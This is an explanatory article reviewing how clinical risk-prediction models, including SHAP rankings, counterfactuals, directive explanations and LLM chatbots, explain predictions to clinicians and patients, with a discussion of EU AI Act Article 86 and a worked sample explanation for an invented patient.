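| Clinician choosing a treatment | What would each treatment do to the patient's risk? | Predictions under intervention | No |
| Patient deciding what to do | What should I do first, and how much would it help? | Possible steps, with their effects, burden and timing | No |

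### Most published explanations suit developers

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* covers 75 studies of sepsis models. These studies included explanations far more often than the evidence a clinician would need before trusting a prediction.

| What the study reported | Studies (of 75) |
|---|---|
| An explanation method | 64 |
| Calibration | 38 |
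| An analysis of usefulness for decisions | 37 |
| A test on patients from an independent source | 27 |
| A prospective evaluation | 3 |

Most of the explanations ranked features for the model as a whole. A developer can use this ranking to notice that a model depends on an absurd feature, but the ranking is the same for every patient, and few studies linked it to a decision. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a similar gap in another specialty, where researchers often produce heat maps and attributions but rarely check whether clinicians understand them or can use them to talk to patients.

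Clinicians may still like these rankings. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, showed ten heart specialists and general physicians three patient cases with several kinds of explanation. The clinicians rated the usefulness of each kind from 1 to 5, giving an average of 4.5 to the SHAP ranking for the whole model, 4.2 to counterfactual statements and 3.1 to LIME. They praised the ranking for showing immediately what mattered most. But it described the model rather than any of the three patients, so its high score is weak evidence of how well it would support a decision about one of them.

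The same system also makes good use of attributions for developers. It stores them with each model version, so developers can compare versions to see whether retraining has changed which features the model depends on.

### What a clinician needs before relying on a prediction

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, in fields from general practice to surgery. They showed the clinicians SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a model made of short rules. The SHAP scores were popular because they were simple, but this also made some of the clinicians suspicious. One found such a simple explanation of a complex decision almost "not believable".

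About half of the clinicians brought up the model's background without being asked. They wanted to know which patients the developers used to train and test the model, how many there were, and how the developers validated it. Clinicians also wanted to see how certain each prediction was. One said that doctors remain responsible for the decision and may be uncomfortable with that when the reasoning was not their own, which more information may not solve. The interviews were short, and people with strong views on AI may have been more willing to take part, so the interviews are better for identifying needs than for measuring how common each one is.

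*Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (2025) describes a system that predicts death in patients with heart failure and uses language models to answer a fixed set of questions like these. One answer covers how certain the prediction is, based on the patient's score, the decision threshold and the model's local performance. Another suggests tests or record checks that could make the prediction more certain. Two outside specialists reviewed the answers, which is enough to find obvious problems but not to show that the system improves decisions.

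Suppose the invented patient's high blood pressure reading came just after they had climbed the stairs. If their pressure is really normal, the model's prediction should be 16%, not 25%. A clinician who thinks there is a 30% chance of this can average the two:

$$0.7\times25+0.3\times16=22.3$$

Repeating the measurement would show which prediction applies. The SHAP chart is a poor guide to how much an error would matter, because it attributes 6 points to blood pressure, while correcting a wrong entry would change the prediction by 9. For this task, a screen should show how the prediction would change if a doubtful entry were corrected.

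### When "predicted risk" becomes "risk"

For a clinician choosing a treatment, the most useful format is a table of the patient's estimated risk under each option, like the one for Jane. One of the Dutch clinicians wanted to know, before an operation, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. An attribution might help with the first by showing why the model predicts a complication, but preventing the complication requires knowing what causes it.

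Counterfactuals seem to show what a patient could change. Röber and colleagues report that their interviewees saw how a counterfactual might be used to improve a patient's prognosis, but questioned whether a change that lowers the prediction would also lower the patient's actual risk. One objected that a counterfactual describes some other patient, and asked why a doctor should look at that particular patient.

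The statements that Hossain and colleagues tested make this mistake easier. They describe their system with the example that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce *predicted* risk, but in the example from the clinicians' test, this "would decrease risk by 15%". Omitting "predicted" turns a fact about the model into a claim about treatment. One clinician liked such statements because "I can tell the patient what to change".

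The 15% is also ambiguous. For a patient with a 25% risk, it could mean a fall to about 21% (relative) or to 10% (absolute).

### Adding an action to the explanation

Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, propose explanations that state what to do. A directive explanation combines a counterfactual with the actions that lead to it. To find those actions, they use a Markov decision process, a standard model for planning when results are uncertain. It contains

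$$P(s,a,s')$$

the probability that action $a$ takes a person from state $s$ to state $s'$. Each action also has a cost, which can differ from person to person. A program then searches for the actions that best lead from the current record to the target.

This allows for failed attempts, which a counterfactual leaves out. Suppose each supported attempt to stop smoking has a one-in-five chance of success, whatever happened before. The invented patient would then need five attempts on average, but the counterfactual shows a single change from "smoker" to "non-smoker". The chance of success has to come from studies of people trying to quit, because the prediction model has no information about attempts.

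Singh and colleagues used 15 loan decisions to test whether people like such explanations. In one, a lender had refused a loan to Evan, who earned $30,000 and would have needed more than $42,000 to be approved. One version gave only the income he needed, a second added a specific action, and a third added a general kind of action. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand and took the actions from financial advice websites, not from the model.

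The 54 participants ranked the version with a specific action first 49% of the time, the general version 26% and the version without an action 25%. They ranked the version without an action last just over half the time. But they were playing the part of a loan officer, so their rankings reflect what they would be willing to tell a customer, not what customers would want to hear or be able to do.

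Preferences also depended on the situation. Many participants found it condescending to advise someone to earn more, for example by changing jobs. One pointed out that Evan might not be able to increase his income. A patient who has been trying to lose weight for years could find "lose weight" just as condescending. Clinicians can avoid some of this by first asking what the patient has already tried, and a program that produces advice should collect the same information.

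### A diabetes dashboard for clinicians and patients

Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to health in *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*. They first showed SHAP charts from an existing tool to four health workers in Slovenia. The health workers found the charts too complex and wanted to see only the important factors, suggest actions to patients and show patients how serious their condition was.

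The resulting dashboard predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes from primary care records. It has five parts:

- the patient's details and predicted risk
- a summary that compares each changeable measurement with its recommended range and with other patients
- SHAP values for the changeable features only
- recommendations based on counterfactuals
- a chart of the patient's predicted risk over time

Users can change a value and see how the prediction changes. The recommendations use ordinary language, so a change from "low" to "moderate" physical activity becomes advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day. Each recommendation has a difficulty label and an estimated reduction in risk.

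Both additions need better evidence. The dashboard labels a change in a measurement "easy" if it is no more than 10%, so reducing a BMI from 31 to 28 counts as easy, although someone who weighs 90 kg would have to lose almost 9 kg. The dashboard estimates the reduction in risk by changing the model's input, so the estimate is a drop in the prediction, not the effect of a treatment. In an early test, one health professional nevertheless said that patients who tried a lower blood sugar value on the screen "can see how it improves their health".

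The main test involved 45 health professionals and 51 people with diabetes. When asked to suggest actions for a high-risk patient, all 45 professionals and 45 of the 51 patients gave answers the researchers marked correct. But 31% of the professionals and 43% of the patients did not fully justify their answers. Among patients over 50, the figure was 58%. The questions were about information on the dashboard, so the scores show that people could use it, not that the actions they suggested would have prevented diabetes.

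The summary was considered the most actionable part by 64% of the professionals and 69% of the patients. It shows which measurements are outside ranges set by health experts, so its usefulness comes from medical knowledge, not from explaining the model. In the early test, too, most of the health professionals relied on what they already knew when suggesting actions. One found the automatic recommendations too general, and another wanted information about diet and medication.

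The study tested all five parts together, so it cannot show how well people would have done with the summary alone. It still gives designers a good reason to put recommended ranges beside a patient's values, which is easy to do and does not require SHAP.

### Advice from a chatbot

Members of the same group later built a chatbot by connecting GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model, to a model that predicts heart disease (*Show Me How*; Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025). When a user asks how to lower a patient's risk, a program generates counterfactuals from the changeable features, and the chatbot presents them as advice with steps and reasons. Users can say that a step is impractical and get another.

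The chatbot was easy to use. Of 34 participants, 32 completed a task of finding ways to lower a sample patient's risk, in about three minutes on average. The participants had little or no experience with AI, but 20 had used chatbots before. Of these 20, 65% also checked the advice against the charts, compared with 29% of those new to chatbots. The newcomers still trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did.

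The researchers recommend prompts that make the language model give causal reasoning for each recommendation, but the recommendations are based on counterfactuals from a model trained on associations in health survey data. One participant described discussing ways to "fix my walking ability" to reduce the risk of heart disease. Exercise may well help, but heart disease can also cause difficulty walking. Changing that entry could lower the predicted risk whether the difficulty is a cause or an effect of the disease. The chatbot's reasons may be medically sound, since a language model has learned from a great deal of medical text, but the reader cannot tell which statements come from the prediction model and which the chatbot has added.

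Bhattacharya and colleagues also recommend filtering out advice that contradicts common sense, such as telling an overweight young person to exercise less. This protects patients from the worst advice, but it also hides a warning sign, because the model's sensible-looking recommendations rest on the same kind of associations and are no better supported. Developers should therefore keep a record of what the filter removes.

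The researchers found no invented or harmful answers in the conversations. This is reassuring, but checking for invented facts does not show whether the chatbot presented a real association as a cause.

### Turning SHAP values into prose

Other systems give the language model SHAP values instead of counterfactuals. *Explainable AI for Mental Health Emergency Returns* (2025) describes a system that combines SHAP values with the patient's data and population statistics and writes a narrative meant to reflect clinical reasoning, although that reasoning does not come from the SHAP values.

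The language model may also misread the numbers. While developing *ContextualSHAP*, researchers found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the patient's own on a waterfall chart. For the invented patient, that error could swap the predicted risk of 25% and the baseline of 2%. The researchers added definitions of the symbols to the prompt, a reminder that a prediction is not a diagnosis, and advice to consult a professional.

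Evaluations of such texts mostly measure whether they are clear and mention the right features. In *NEURON* (2026), generated narratives scored 0.79 out of 1 for making sense, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP output alone, and they covered features that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP contribution. A narrative could score well on both measures and still wrongly describe every feature as a cause, which is the mistake that matters most to a patient looking for advice.

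*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes a closer check of a system that explains predictions from clinical notes without SHAP. A senior endocrinologist judged a small set of cases before and after reading the explanations, which never changed the endocrinologist's judgement. Some explanations closely matched the endocrinologist's reasoning, while others sounded plausible but put too much weight on weak or irrelevant signs. A patient would be less able than an endocrinologist to tell the two kinds apart.

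An explanation that stays close to the patient's record is less likely to contain invented details. *CHiRPE* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs of psychosis risk in interview transcripts. After consulting clinicians, the researchers added a format that shows the sentence with the highest average SHAP contribution towards the prediction, instead of a chart of single words. A clinician can read that sentence and judge whether it is a reason for concern. The system also generates a short narrative that quotes the person interviewed.

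Reviewers could check generated advice for causal claims by asking what evidence each sentence needs. Here are three sentences about the invented patient's smoking.

| Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate is higher partly because your record lists you as a smoker. | An attribution |
| If your record said "non-smoker", the model would estimate 15%. | A second run of the model |
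| If you stop smoking, your risk will fall to about 18%. | Studies of the effect of stopping |

A language model can easily move from the first sentence to the third, because all three sound like answers to the same question. A system that has only SHAP values should not produce the third.

### What European law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The organisation that used the system must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. According to DATUREX's *Art. 86 AI Act*, the right covers decisions that are based on a system listed in the Act's Annex III, with one exception, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

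Article 86 leaves out many clinical prediction models. It applies only to uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. Software that counts as a medical device is usually classed as high-risk under separate rules for regulated products, so Article 86 covers it only if its use also appears in Annex III.

It is unclear when patients can enforce this right. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the Annex III postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied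 since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so it is uncertain whether a patient could enforce the right before December 2027.

A list of features would probably not satisfy Article 86 by itself. It could help describe the main elements of a decision, but it would not show how much the prediction influenced the decision or what else the clinician considered. A hospital could also meet the requirement without telling the patient what to change, because the article is about understanding a decision already made.

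### A sample explanation for the invented patient

Suppose the invented model predicts cardiovascular disease within ten years. The hospital has followed 400 earlier patients with predictions close to 25%, and 100 of them developed the disease. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate in this group is

$$0.25\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{400}}\approx0.25\pm0.04$$

or about 21% to 29%. The effects of the two steps are those calculated earlier from published relative risks. The last column shows whether the prediction model can supply each part.

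| Part | What the patient reads | From the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Of 100 people with the same risk factors as you, we expect about 25 to develop heart disease or have a stroke in the next ten years. We cannot tell which 25. | Yes |
| Uncertainty | We checked this figure against earlier patients at this hospital. The true number is probably between 21 and 29. | **No:** follow-up of earlier patients |
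| Main contributors | The estimate is higher than for a younger non-smoker with normal blood pressure because you are over 65, you smoke and your blood pressure is high. Please tell us if any of this is wrong. | Yes, with an attribution |
| What you can change | You can stop smoking and lower your blood pressure. You cannot change your age, so your risk will not fall to that of a younger person. | **No:** medical knowledge and the patient's situation |
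| Effect of each step | Either step would lower the number from 25 to about 18. Both together would lower it to about 13. These figures come from studies of other people, and we are less sure about the two steps together. | **No:** studies of treatment effects |
| Order | We suggest treating your blood pressure now, because that should take about a month. Stopping smoking often takes longer, so start now if you feel ready. | **No:** timing, burden and the patient's preferences |
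| Whom to ask | Your doctor can discuss tablets and their side effects with you. A stop-smoking adviser can help you plan an attempt. Do not start or stop a medicine because of this estimate alone. | **No:** local services |

The sample names the main contributors but leaves out their SHAP values. Smoking's value of 7 points happens to equal the estimated benefit of stopping, so showing the values would encourage the patient to read each one as the benefit of changing that factor. A clinician who wants to check the model can open the full chart on a separate screen.

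The order depends most on the conversation. A patient who has had bad side effects from blood pressure tablets might prefer to quit smoking first, and one who has just lost a partner might want to put that off. The clinician can change that row without rerunning the model.

Before using such a page, a clinic should test it by asking patients what their risk would be after both steps. The correct answer is "about 13 in 100." If a patient answers "the same as a healthy younger person," they have missed that age limits how far their risk can fall, and the clinic should reword the page.
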